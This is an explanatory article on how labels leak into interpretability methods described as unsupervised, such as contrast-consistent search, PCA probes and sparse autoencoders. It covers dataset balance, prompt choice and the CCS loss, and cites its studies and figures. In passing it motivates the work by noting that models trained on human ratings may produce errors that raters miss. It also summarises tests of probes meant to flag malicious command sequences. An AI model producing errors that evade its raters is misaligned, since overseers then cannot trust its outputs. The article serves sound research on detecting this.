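# Hidden supervision in interpretability methods described as unsupervised

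## What it means to find something without labels

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Several of its methods search a language model's internal numbers for a property, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a film review. Researchers describe some of these methods as unsupervised because the step that fits the method to the data uses no labels, meaning right answers. Hidden supervision is the use of labels elsewhere in such a procedure. For example, a researcher may use them to choose the examples or to keep the best of several runs. How much this matters depends on what a paper claims to have found and why anyone wanted a method without labels.

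### Activations, directions and the tools that read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers for each. It revises each list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its results to the list it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this running total as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 320 activations. Anyone looking for a property has to choose which activations to examine before applying any method.

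An activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space, so each is a list of 4,096 numbers. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The sum is the activation's score. With two numbers instead of 4,096, the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give a score of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If positive reviews mostly score high on some direction and negative reviews mostly score low, the direction separates reviews by sentiment.

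A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, consisting of a direction and a cut-off. To train one with supervision, a researcher might run a thousand reviews through the model, label each as positive or negative, and use an optimiser to adjust the direction until the probe's scores match the labels as closely as possible.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. For example, the four activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) have a variance of 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the first component is the horizontal axis and accounts for four fifths of the total variance. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so PCA doesn't determine whether that axis points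 left or right.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) fits a linear probe without being told which answers are correct. It uses contrast pairs, each made by completing one question with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The fit favours a probe that gives the two versions confident, opposite scores, on the reasoning that exactly one of them is true.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the data. Training penalises reconstruction errors and sums with many terms. The activation at the word "dreadful" might become 5.2 times entry 311 plus 1.4 times entry 8,020. Researchers call these entries features, a word they also use more loosely for any property that activations encode. The entries start out with only numbers, and a person or a second language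 model names them later from the texts that activate them.

### Why anyone would do without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces CCS and gives reasons for working without labels. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may produce errors that the raters miss. A supervised probe has much the same weakness. If the people who label the training statements share a misconception, the best-fitting direction will follow it, and testing the probe on more statements labelled by the same people will not reveal the problem.

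Some claims also can't be labelled because no judge can check them, and reading the model's internal state would be most useful for these claims. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, reject the conclusions that Burns and colleagues drew from CCS, but they agree that supervision is difficult because there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people think it knows.

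An unsupervised method seems to offer a way to handle questions that people cannot answer. If the fitting uses no human answers, the procedure is the same for these questions as for answerable ones, so success on the answerable ones gives some reason to expect success on the rest. Hidden supervision weakens this inference, because if answers slipped in while the researcher was working on answerable questions, the method had help that it will not have on the others. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) add in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that failures may go unnoticed where no answers exist.

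Even when a method uses no hidden supervision, it can be hard to tell what the direction it finds represents. On questions that people can answer, "this is true" and "a well-informed person would say this is true" nearly always coincide, so human answers barely help distinguish a direction that represents one from a direction that represents the other. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the reply that a model encodes only a few such truth-like properties, which someone could list and sort through. A model that predicts internet text can use the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth.

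### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a property can be read from the activations, that the property is salient there, and that a direction is the model's own representation of the concept. "Without labels" has to mean something different for each claim.

A property is decodable from activations if a simple function of them, usually a linear probe, predicts it on examples not used to fit that function. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example. If a probe at one layer predicts whether a model will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts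 that a probe can also do well by memorising word identities, and that researchers introduced control tasks, which assign random labels to word types, to detect this.

Testing whether a property can be read from a model's activations always requires labels, because someone has to say which examples have the property. "Without labels" can therefore describe only how a direction is fitted. The phrase is still meaningful there, because if PCA produces a direction that predicts sentiment, it did so without optimizing the direction for sentiment, as fitting a supervised probe would.

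Salience is how strongly a property shows in the activations, for instance as variance or as clear clusters. Burns and colleagues argued that truth is salient. CCS often worked with very little data, and the top principal component of the differences between the halves of contrast pairs often separated true answers from false ones. Calling a property salient is a claim about how it ranks against other properties. To make that claim without labels, a researcher has to rank the components using the activations alone and report whichever comes first, using labels only afterwards to identify it. Someone who goes down the list until a component matches the answers has shown that the property is readable, but less salient than whatever ranked above it.

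The ranking depends on the dataset as well as the model. Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, each with a label for factual correctness and an unrelated label for political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about correctness, every method they tried except ensembles of PCA probes gave predictions that matched political leaning more closely. They hypothesize that this is because political leaning is more salient than correctness.

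Salience does not measure importance either. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify its inputs by an easy rule and, separately, by a hard one. It applied both perfectly to new inputs. But the easy rule accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for around 5 percent. A plot of the top components showed clusters for the easy rule only. SAEs probably share this bias. Their training penalises reconstruction error, so they favour whatever carries high variance, as *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) points out. They may therefore neglect properties that matter to the computation.

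Calling a direction the model's own representation of a concept is a much stronger claim. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Lampinen and colleagues use a similar working rule, counting a pattern of activity as a representation if one can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way.

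Few candidates pass tests this strict. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied two-digit arithmetic in three open models. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit (1) and the carry (2) both follow from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for one quantity can succeed by decoding another. With unmodified activations, the quantity was decodable in 89 percent of the combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. The full set of tests also checked what shape the activations formed, whether that shape belonged to the quantity or to a related one, and whether the model's output depended on it. Only 46 of 1,330 cases, about 3.5 percent, passed every test. Kumar and colleagues consider that count conservative because a case had to clear a threshold at each stage.

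For this last claim, "without labels" would have to mean that the concept's boundaries came from the model too. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that have no natural human description, but a researcher who sets out to find truth has already drawn the boundary. The activations alone cannot determine it either, since Joshi and colleagues cite proofs that no method can recover underlying variables from unlabelled data without some additional structure. Every unsupervised method supplies some structure. Favouring short sums, as an SAE does, adds no information about truth or sentiment, whereas a set of questions that each end once in "Yes" and once in "No" contains a fair amount about what the researcher is looking for.

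### What counts as a label

A label, for these purposes, is any information about the right answer or the intended concept that comes from outside the model's activations. It can take several forms:

- an answer for each example, such as "positive" against review number 17;
- class proportions, such as the knowledge that half of the reviews are positive;
- the choice of the best-scoring option, whether a layer, a prompt, a random seed or one of the two signs of a direction, when the scores come from answers;
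- the choice of concept, as when someone decides to look for truth and writes questions that vary in truth and in little else;
- the name that someone gives to a direction afterwards, having looked at the examples that score high on it.

Information other than per-example answers can also act as supervision, though less obviously. Burns and colleagues fitted CCS without per-example answers and state where they used other information. They balanced the classes in their datasets and reported the higher of the accuracies from the two possible signs. For one experiment, they trained on the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, meaning the one under which the model's direct answers were most often right.

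Lao (2026), in *Unlabeled ≠ No Human Supervision in Visual Learning*, defines supervision much more broadly. Photographers centre the objects they care about and dataset builders decide which pictures to keep, so a vision network trained on unlabelled images still learns from human judgement. Lao considers the objection that every pipeline involves human choices, which would make the distinction between supervised and unsupervised mostly verbal, and replies that if assumptions are unavoidable, there is all the more reason to state them. This is a good reply, but a narrower definition is more useful for claims about the inside of a language model. Human text shaped everything such a model computes, but this alone does not give a method the right answers or the concept somebody hopes to find.

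Many uses of labels are harmless. If a researcher would have reported the same thing without seeing the labels before deciding what to report, the labels only supplied a score. Canavan and colleagues use labels both to score methods and to set them up. They score every method against held-out answers, which they note would not be available for real tasks beyond human ability. This affects only the score. They also take activations from the layer where CCS performs best on a set of school mathematics problems, and for the unsupervised probes they pick the sign that better ranks true statements above false ones. They could not have made either choice this way without labels.

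Names and scores are less clear cases. A name nearly always fails the test, because calling a direction "sentiment" requires some outside information about sentiment. A researcher who reports a score has also used it to choose the prompt if a low score would have led them to try another one, even if the first prompt worked.

### Inflation and identification by labels

Labels that change what a paper reports can cause two kinds of harm, and the usual safeguard, testing on fresh data, protects against only one.

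Go back to the four activations at (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1), and suppose that they come from four reviews. The horizontal coordinate encodes length, with long reviews on the right. The vertical coordinate encodes sentiment, with positive reviews at the top. PCA returns two directions, and with the better sign for each they score as follows:

| Direction | Accuracy on length | Accuracy on sentiment |
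|---|---|---|
| First component | 100% | 50% |
| Second component | 50% | 100% |

A researcher with sentiment labels keeps the second component and writes that an unsupervised method found sentiment. A reviewer asks for a test on new reviews, and the accuracy is again 100 percent because the activations do encode sentiment. Another researcher, with length labels, keeps the first component, reports length and passes the same kind of test. Neither has made a statistical mistake. This is identification by labels, in which researchers use labels to choose which of several real properties to report. Testing with fresh labels does not correct it, because the test confirms whichever property the researcher chose with the first labels. Reporting the whole table, including the fact that length came first, would help.

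Inflation is a different fault, in which a score is too high because the researcher made a choice using the same labels that produced the score. Suppose the activations encode neither property, and someone tries a hundred unrelated directions that each sort twenty reviews no better than chance. The best of the hundred will most likely get fifteen or sixteen right. On twenty new reviews it will get about ten, so fresh labels do correct inflation.

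Farquhar and colleagues created a case close to the toy example in a real model. They inserted into film reviews a sentence saying that a character named Alice thinks the review is positive or negative, chosen at random. In Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the sentiment of the review. The activations contained both. A plot of the top three components showed a clear grouping by Alice's opinion, with subgroups by sentiment, so a researcher with sentiment labels could have found sentiment among the weaker directions.

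The toy example is too clean in one respect, since each component there encodes exactly one property. A direction can also mix them. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short demonstration. Let *T* be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, let *N* be 1 for a long review and 0 for a short one, and compare the score *T* with the score *T* + 0.5*N*. Under the mixed score, positive reviews get 1 or 1.5 and negative reviews get 0 or 0.5. Both scores rank every positive review above every negative one, so no test of ranking on sentiment labels can tell them apart, but only the mixed score changes when a review gets longer. (Klein states the result for any two binary properties and any weight between 0 and 1.)

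The effect is large when two properties are correlated in the training examples. In one experiment, Klein trained probes to detect sentiment about the service in restaurant reviews, using training data in which sentiment about the food agreed with it 90 percent of the time. Among probes for Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically as good as the best, changing only the opinion of the food in a review moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between the two service classes. Choosing probes by how they rank reviews in which food and service disagree reduced this sensitivity with little loss of accuracy. That check requires a second set of labels, for the unwanted property, and covers only properties that researchers have already identified.

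## Preparing the examples: datasets, contrast pairs and prompts

Before CCS fits a probe, a researcher picks the questions, writes two answers to each and adjusts the activations so that the difference between true and false statements stands out. This preparation uses the correct answers at several points, although the fitting does not. Random answers would work just as well at some of these points, but the correct ones are essential at others.

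### From a dataset to a pair of activations

Burns and colleagues started from ten public datasets with known answers. These included film and product reviews (IMDB and Amazon), texts sorted by topic (AG News and DBpedia), pairs of texts in which one may or may not follow from the other (RTE), everyday situations with two possible causes or effects (COPA), and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ). CCS needs questions with two possible answers, exactly one of which is right. Reviews fit this easily, since each is positive or negative. DBpedia has 14 topics, so for each text they paired the right topic with a random one from the other 13 and asked which fitted. They did the same for AG News, which has four topics.

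This step uses the answer to every question. Two topics drawn at random would include the right one for only one DBpedia text in seven, and questions about the other texts would have no right answer. A researcher without labels could instead ask about one topic at a time, as in "Is this text about an animal?", which always has a right answer. But if the topics are equally common, the right answer is "No" for 13 texts out of 14, and this imbalance causes a different problem, described below.

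In the contrast pair for the review "I loved this movie", one version ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". Burns and colleagues ran both through the model and, by default, took the activation at the last token of the last layer. The activations differ for at least two reasons. The texts end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. The first difference is a nuisance because a probe that detected only the final word would give the two halves of every pair confident, opposite scores, which would satisfy the CCS objective.

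Burns and colleagues therefore compute the average activation of all the "Yes" versions and subtract it from each of them, then do the same for the "No" versions. Suppose that along some direction the ending "Yes" adds 10 to the score and the ending "No" takes 10 away. The two averages contain that +10 and −10, so subtracting them removes the effect of the ending and leaves only how each statement differs from others with the same ending.

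The subtraction needs no answers, but someone must decide which difference is unwanted. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, describe it as removing the most salient difference within the pairs. They extend it by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, to remove other unwanted properties too. Canavan and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with an added professor's opinion, and it did not appreciably improve on the plain subtraction.

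The averages are also specific to a batch of questions. When Burns and colleagues tested a probe from one dataset on another, they computed new averages for the second dataset. Under this procedure a probe can't classify a single question on its own, because the average of one activation is that activation, and subtracting it leaves zero. With a larger batch, the probe's results depend on the mix of answers in it.

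### Why half of the answers should be "Yes"

Every contrast pair contains one true and one false statement, so true and false statements are always equally common. But the share of questions whose right answer is "Yes" can vary, and Burns and colleagues used the labels to balance it in each dataset.

Suppose that, along some direction, truth contributes +1 to the score of a true statement and −1 to the score of a false one. If a share *p* of the "Yes" completions are true, the average contribution is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 for the "Yes" completions and 1 − 2*p* for the "No" completions.

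When the right answer to a question is "Yes", its "Yes" half scores 1 − (2*p* − 1) = 2(1 − *p*) after the subtraction and its "No" half scores −1 − (1 − 2*p*) = −2(1 − *p*). The gap, "Yes" minus "No", is 4(1 − *p*). When the right answer is "No", the halves score −2*p* and 2*p*, and the gap is −4*p*. The probe answers "Yes" when the gap is positive.

| Share of "Yes" answers (*p*) | Gap if the answer is "Yes" | Gap if the answer is "No" | Variance of the gap |
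|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | no such questions | 0 |

Real activations are noisy. If the noise in the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a probe pointing exactly along truth gets about 2 percent of questions wrong on balanced data. At *p* = 0.9, it gets 34 percent of the "Yes" questions wrong, and its overall accuracy is 69 percent, compared with 90 percent for answering "Yes" every time.

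Part of this problem is easy to fix. The gaps for the two kinds of question are always 4 apart, so the probe still ranks them equally well and only the cut-off is wrong. Correcting the cut-off requires knowing *p*, which is itself a label. Finding the direction is the more serious problem. PCA on the gaps picks the direction of largest variance, and the variance due to truth, 16*p*(1 − *p*), falls from 4 to 1.44 as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. An unrelated property with a variance of 2 would rank below truth in the balanced data and above it in the lopsided data. CCS also tends to favour high-variance directions, as Schouten and Bloem (2025) found in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*.

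Angsten and Hays (2023) noticed the dependence on balance while trying to replicate the original results. In *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, they tested it by discarding questions with one of the two answers until the datasets reached a chosen imbalance. On IMDB, performance fell considerably once the split reached 20/80. On RTE, the decline was milder and became considerable at 10/90. They also found CCS surprisingly robust on some datasets, so moderate imbalance is not a reason to dismiss a result.

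On IMDB, the reported accuracy and AUROC both fell. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "Yes" question above a randomly chosen "No" question (random guessing gives 0.5). A misplaced cut-off cannot lower AUROC, so the fall in AUROC suggests that CCS was also finding worse directions.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0 to 100 percent, using Llama 3.1 8B and solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. The calculation predicts that probes from CCS and PCA will fail at both extremes. When every solution was correct, the probes did much worse than with balanced training. When every solution was incorrect, they did about as well or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

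One possible explanation, which they did not test, is that some wrong solutions are more wrong than others. The calculation assigns −1 to every false statement. If some errors appear more strongly in the activations than others, that variation remains after the subtraction and may lie along the direction of truth. Whatever the cause, class proportions alone do not predict how much harm an imbalance will do.

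Canavan and colleagues' other test is closer to the intended use. Each example is a sequence of ten computer commands, and the malicious sequences download and run malware. They trained on sets that were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. With 99 or 100 percent safe examples, no method that relied on the training set exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 with either Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. A supervised probe fitted instead to simple labelled statements about which number is larger reached 0.87 with the 70B model. With the 8B model it reached only 0.67, while CCS trained on the balanced set reached 0.75.

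In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, Canavan and colleagues report that salient properties such as answer length already made performance low on balanced data, and that imbalance often lowered it further. A probe could also do better than chance by recognising a weaker model's style, because the data had been prepared so that this model wrote at least one command in 58 percent of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

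Researchers can sometimes balance a dataset without knowing the correct answers. If each question offers two options, they can randomise the order so that "choice 1" is right about half of the time. With 1,000 questions, the share will usually be between 47 and 53 percent. Burns and colleagues did this for AG News and DBpedia, so the labels mattered much more for creating the two options than for balancing the datasets.

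The coin toss does not help with a plain yes-or-no question, such as Angsten and Hays's example of whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic. The answer is hopefully "No" nearly every time, and nobody knows which plans to discard to balance the answers. Canavan and colleagues suggest getting rough labels from a weak classifier, such as the model's own direct answers, and resampling the questions to balance those labels. They add that this may fail when some other property is more salient than truth, since the rough labels could then reflect that property.

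The baseline in the original paper also relies on balance. Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the model's zero-shot answers. Because models often favour either "Yes" or "No", the researchers moved the cut-off until half of the answers were "Yes". This raised the baseline's average accuracy from 62.8 to 67.2 percent, against 71.2 percent for CCS. The comparison is fair because both methods benefit from balanced data. But on a dataset where 90 percent of the correct answers are "Yes", the adjustment would cap the baseline's accuracy at 60 percent, so the four-point advantage of CCS is little evidence of how the two would compare there.

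### Datasets and models chosen because the method works on them

Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on nine datasets with Llama-2-7b, repeating each fit from 30 random starting points. The average accuracies at the answer token ranged from perfect to little better than chance. To study what each part of the CCS fit contributes, they then kept only the datasets on which CCS had done well.

| Dataset | Average accuracy of CCS | Kept for the second experiment |
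|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100% | yes |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | yes |
| Locations of cities | 99% | yes |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | yes |
| IMDB reviews | 87% | yes |
| EntailmentBank | 79% | no |
| SNLI | 71% | no |
| COPA | 59% | no |
| RTE | 54% | no |

Accuracy averages 96 percent on the five datasets they kept and 82 percent on all nine. The choice makes sense for their purpose, because removing part of a method that already fails reveals little, and they published the full list first. Farquhar and colleagues also used only three of the ten original datasets, leaving out the others for legal reasons or because Burns and colleagues had reported poor accuracy on them. They wanted to show that CCS can be made to fail, so they gave it the best chance by starting with datasets where it normally works. But the accuracies in such follow-up papers can mislead a reader who takes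 them as typical, because the datasets were chosen by comparing predictions with answers.

COPA is an example of what can be lost by dropping a dataset where CCS fails. Each question describes a situation and offers two possible causes or effects. In one, a man cuts into a long line, and the narrator either confronts him or smiles at him. Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS fit with a calculation that ranks directions by how much the differences within pairs vary relative to the activations themselves. On COPA, the top direction followed sentiment, with unpleasant options scoring high and pleasant ones low. The second direction predicted the right answer with 70 percent accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs.

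Llama-2-7b therefore had some of the relevant information. But the options differed in pleasantness as well as plausibility, and the first direction tracked pleasantness. A researcher who has the answers can keep the second direction and report that it tracks plausibility, but they would be using labels to identify it. Dropping COPA because CCS scores 59 percent on it hides the kind of failure that matters when researchers don't have the answers.

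The same calculation can be used to screen datasets without labels. It gives each direction a number, called an eigenvalue, that measures the strength of the contrast along it. On the Amazon reviews one eigenvalue stands well above the rest, on COPA two do, and on SNLI they are spread out. Schouten and Bloem found the flatter patterns in exactly the cases where CCS was unreliable. A researcher could therefore keep only the datasets with a single outstanding eigenvalue. This would check that the pairs isolate one property, but not that the property is truth.

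The choice of model can also introduce supervision. Of the six models that Burns and colleagues used, two (RoBERTa and DeBERTa) cannot readily answer questions directly. To give them a zero-shot baseline, the researchers trained both on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled for whether one sentence supports or contradicts the other. They ran CCS on the same tuned versions for ease of comparison. UnifiedQA had supervised training on question answering, including BoolQ, one of the ten test datasets. T0 had trained on nine of the ten, so Burns and colleagues left it out of their averages.

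CCS reached 82.1 percent on UnifiedQA and 78.5 on the tuned DeBERTa, against 61.7 on GPT-J, an ordinary text predictor. The labelled training may not explain the gap, since the models also differ in other ways and the tuned RoBERTa reached only 62.1 percent. When Burns and colleagues tried DeBERTa without the MNLI training, CCS still scored 93.7 percent on the Amazon reviews, almost the same as with it. CCS can therefore work without such training, but this single test on an easy task doesn't show how much the training helps on harder ones.

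Labels used to train a model reach CCS only through the model's activations, so they don't count as hidden supervision here, although choosing UnifiedQA because it scored well would. In either case, if truth is salient in UnifiedQA partly because people trained it on right answers, CCS's success on it is weaker evidence that the method would work on questions nobody could have answered.

### The wording of the prompt

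A prompt template is the fixed wording around each question. For their main results, Burns and colleagues averaged over all 8 to 13 templates for each dataset, so they did not have to choose one. But in their experiment on how little data CCS needs, they trained only on the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset.

They tested the resulting probes on all of the templates, so the choice of template doesn't directly inflate the test score. But finding the best template required labelled answers, which aren't included in the count of examples. The experiment shows that a few unlabelled pairs can be enough once someone has found a template under which the model answers well. A researcher without labelled answers would have to pick a template at random or by a rule, such as choosing the one under which the model's output depends most on the question.

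Farquhar and colleagues measured the effect of prompt wording on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their default template paired each question with a true or false answer, chosen at random, and asked whether the answer was true. A second template added instructions at the start to read each question literally and beware of popular myths, and a third said that a Professor Smith had been given those instructions. They copied the instructions from the original TruthfulQA paper to avoid writing a prompt that would produce the result they expected.

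With Chinchilla, accuracy was poor under the default template and better under the other two, especially for PCA and k-means (which sorts the activations into clusters). Plots of the top principal components also separated true and false answers somewhat more clearly. The pattern was less systematic in the other models. Accuracy with T5-11B mostly stayed at chance whatever the wording, and the clearest gain with its instruction-tuned relative, T5-FLAN-XXL, was for k-means under the professor template. The experiment is good evidence that wording can greatly affect the results, but not that the same wording helps every model.

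Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected knowledge would ignore the added instructions, because they consider them irrelevant to whether an answer is true. That seems too strong, because CCS can only work if the model evaluates the truth of the statement while reading it, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, and a warning about myths might prompt it to do so. The instructions also make clear that "true" does not mean "widely believed". On that reading, the better templates work because they describe the intended concept more precisely, which is a legitimate use of a prompt.

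It doesn't help with choosing a template, though. A researcher might have guessed beforehand that the literal instructions would do better, but needed the answers to confirm it. On questions that nobody can answer, three reasonable templates could give three different probes, and there would be no test score for choosing between them. A fair report of results on answerable questions would give the accuracy under every template tried, since the spread indicates how much accuracy a poor guess would lose.

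### Testing only on questions the model can answer

A good reply to some of these complaints is that a method that reads a model's knowledge cannot succeed where the model has none, so testing it on such questions would be pointless. Burns and colleagues state the condition that a supervised probe on the same activations should reach high accuracy if someone had the labels to fit it. The 54 percent on RTE may mean only that Llama-2-7b can't judge whether one text follows from another.

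The reply justifies screening datasets with a supervised probe and then claiming that CCS finds truth where truth is decodable, but it doesn't justify screening them by whether CCS itself succeeds. In the original paper, supervised probes averaged 83.7 percent accuracy and CCS 71.2 percent across datasets and all models except T0. For GPT-J, the figures were 78.1 and 61.7 percent. Dropping the datasets where CCS does badly would shrink these gaps without improving the method.

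The supervised probe must also do well on questions it was not fitted to. On the DBpedia topics, Farquhar and colleagues found that every unsupervised method was near chance with T5-11B while a supervised probe solved the task, and concluded that the information was present but perhaps not salient enough. However, they report the supervised probe's accuracy on its own training data. A probe with many parameters can fit a modest training set very well even if the activations contain nothing useful, so this comparison doesn't show whether CCS missed anything.

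Even a properly screened test supports only a conditional claim, and nobody can check the condition on questions beyond human ability. Canavan and colleagues studied what happens when the condition fails for part of a dataset. They mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political statements that have no objectively right answer, and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. Ideally, the mathematics scores would be extreme and the political scores would be in the middle. To test this, they measured the share of the variance in an equal mixture that came from variation among the mathematics scores. This share is close to 100 percent in the ideal case and 50 percent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

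Some methods ranked the mathematics examples well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised method scored below 60 percent on the measure of confidence. Bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels examples and then uses those labels to guide the next round, ended up classifying all the politically liberal statements as correct. CCS mostly separated the mathematics examples from the political ones.

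## Fitting a direction by consistency instead of answers

Given a set of contrast pairs, CCS fits a direction without using the correct answers. It minimises a loss that depends only on how the probe scores the two halves of each pair. A probe for truth can achieve a very low loss, but so can probes for many other properties. Which one a researcher gets depends largely on how much each property varies in the activations.

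### The two terms of the loss

A CCS probe projects an activation onto a direction, adds a constant and passes the result through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues treat the output as the probability that the statement is true. If *p*⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" half of a pair and *p*⁻ the probability for the "No" half, the loss for that pair is the sum of two terms:

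- consistency: (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²
- confidence: the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, squared

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The confidence term is small when the probe gives at least one of them a probability near 0. Suppose a probe gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability *p*⁺ of 0.9 and "Are cats mammals? No" a probability *p*⁻ of 0.3. The consistency term is (0.9 − (1 − 0.3))² = 0.04, the confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, and the loss is their sum, 0.13. The average of *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ is (0.9 + 0.7)/2 = 0.8, which is above 0.5, so the probe's answer is "Yes".

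| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A useless probe can minimize either term alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement is perfectly consistent, and one that outputs 0 for every statement has a confidence term of zero. The table also has two rows with the same low loss and opposite answers, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

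CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 for the adjusted zero-shot answers and 83.7 for supervised probes. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was 3.2 points for CCS and 6.1 for the zero-shot answers.

Burns and colleagues ran two further tests of whether CCS had found more than a quirk of one dataset or a copy of the model's output. Probes fitted on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8 percent across the datasets, slightly better than probes fitted on each dataset separately. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt, UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS's rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The second result is weaker than it looks, because the wrong answers did not much reduce the accuracy of most of the other models. Burns and colleagues also note that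 correctly answered questions had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the added text may have hurt its accuracy simply by being unfamiliar.

### How much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without a special loss. For each pair, they subtracted the activation of the "No" half from that of the "Yes" half and ran PCA on the differences. The first component, with a cut-off at zero, reached an average accuracy of 70.1 percent. Farquhar and colleagues credit Emmons (2023) with pointing out that this is nearly as good as CCS, which suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and that the loss adds little. PCA scored 20.1 points above chance, compared with 21.2 for CCS. On RoBERTa, PCA beat CCS by 65.7 to 62.1 percent.

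Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested random directions instead of fitting one. They averaged about 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets. The average would be 50 percent if the evaluation didn't use the better of the two signs for each probe, because a random direction is as likely to point away from truth as towards it. Even with the better sign, a random direction can do well only if truth accounts for much of the difference between the halves of a pair. Burns replied that going from 75 to 95 percent would cut the errors to a fifth, and doubted that random directions do so well for most models and datasets. Both points are fair, but 50 percent is still the wrong baseline for the easy datasets.

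It would be a mistake to conclude that consistency is irrelevant, because PCA on the differences rewards it too. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores of the two halves along some direction, each with an average of zero after the usual subtraction. As Laurito and colleagues show, the variance that PCA maximises splits into

Var(*X* − *Y*) = E[*X*²] + E[*Y*²] − 2E[*XY*],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last is large when the halves have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency.

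Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. For example, two independent methods that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 68 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure and take the agreement as a sign that the consistency condition has little effect. But since both methods select for opposite scores within a pair, the agreement shows only that the particular formula matters little. What researchers choose to vary within a pair matters far more, and they make that choice before fitting.

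### Any yes-or-no property can reach the lowest loss

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by arguing that truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a model are likely to be. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss by itself does not single out truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a film review mentions a dog. Let *h* be 1 for the reviews that mention one and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe that gives the "positive" half of each pair the probability *h* and the "negative" half 1 − *h*. Then, for every pair:

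- the consistency term is (*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)))² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0;
- the confidence term is 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is 0;
- the averaged output is (*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*))/2 = *h*.

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot fall below zero and this probe is optimal. It classifies a review as positive exactly when the review mentions a dog, yet even a probe that got the sentiment of every review right could not achieve a lower loss.

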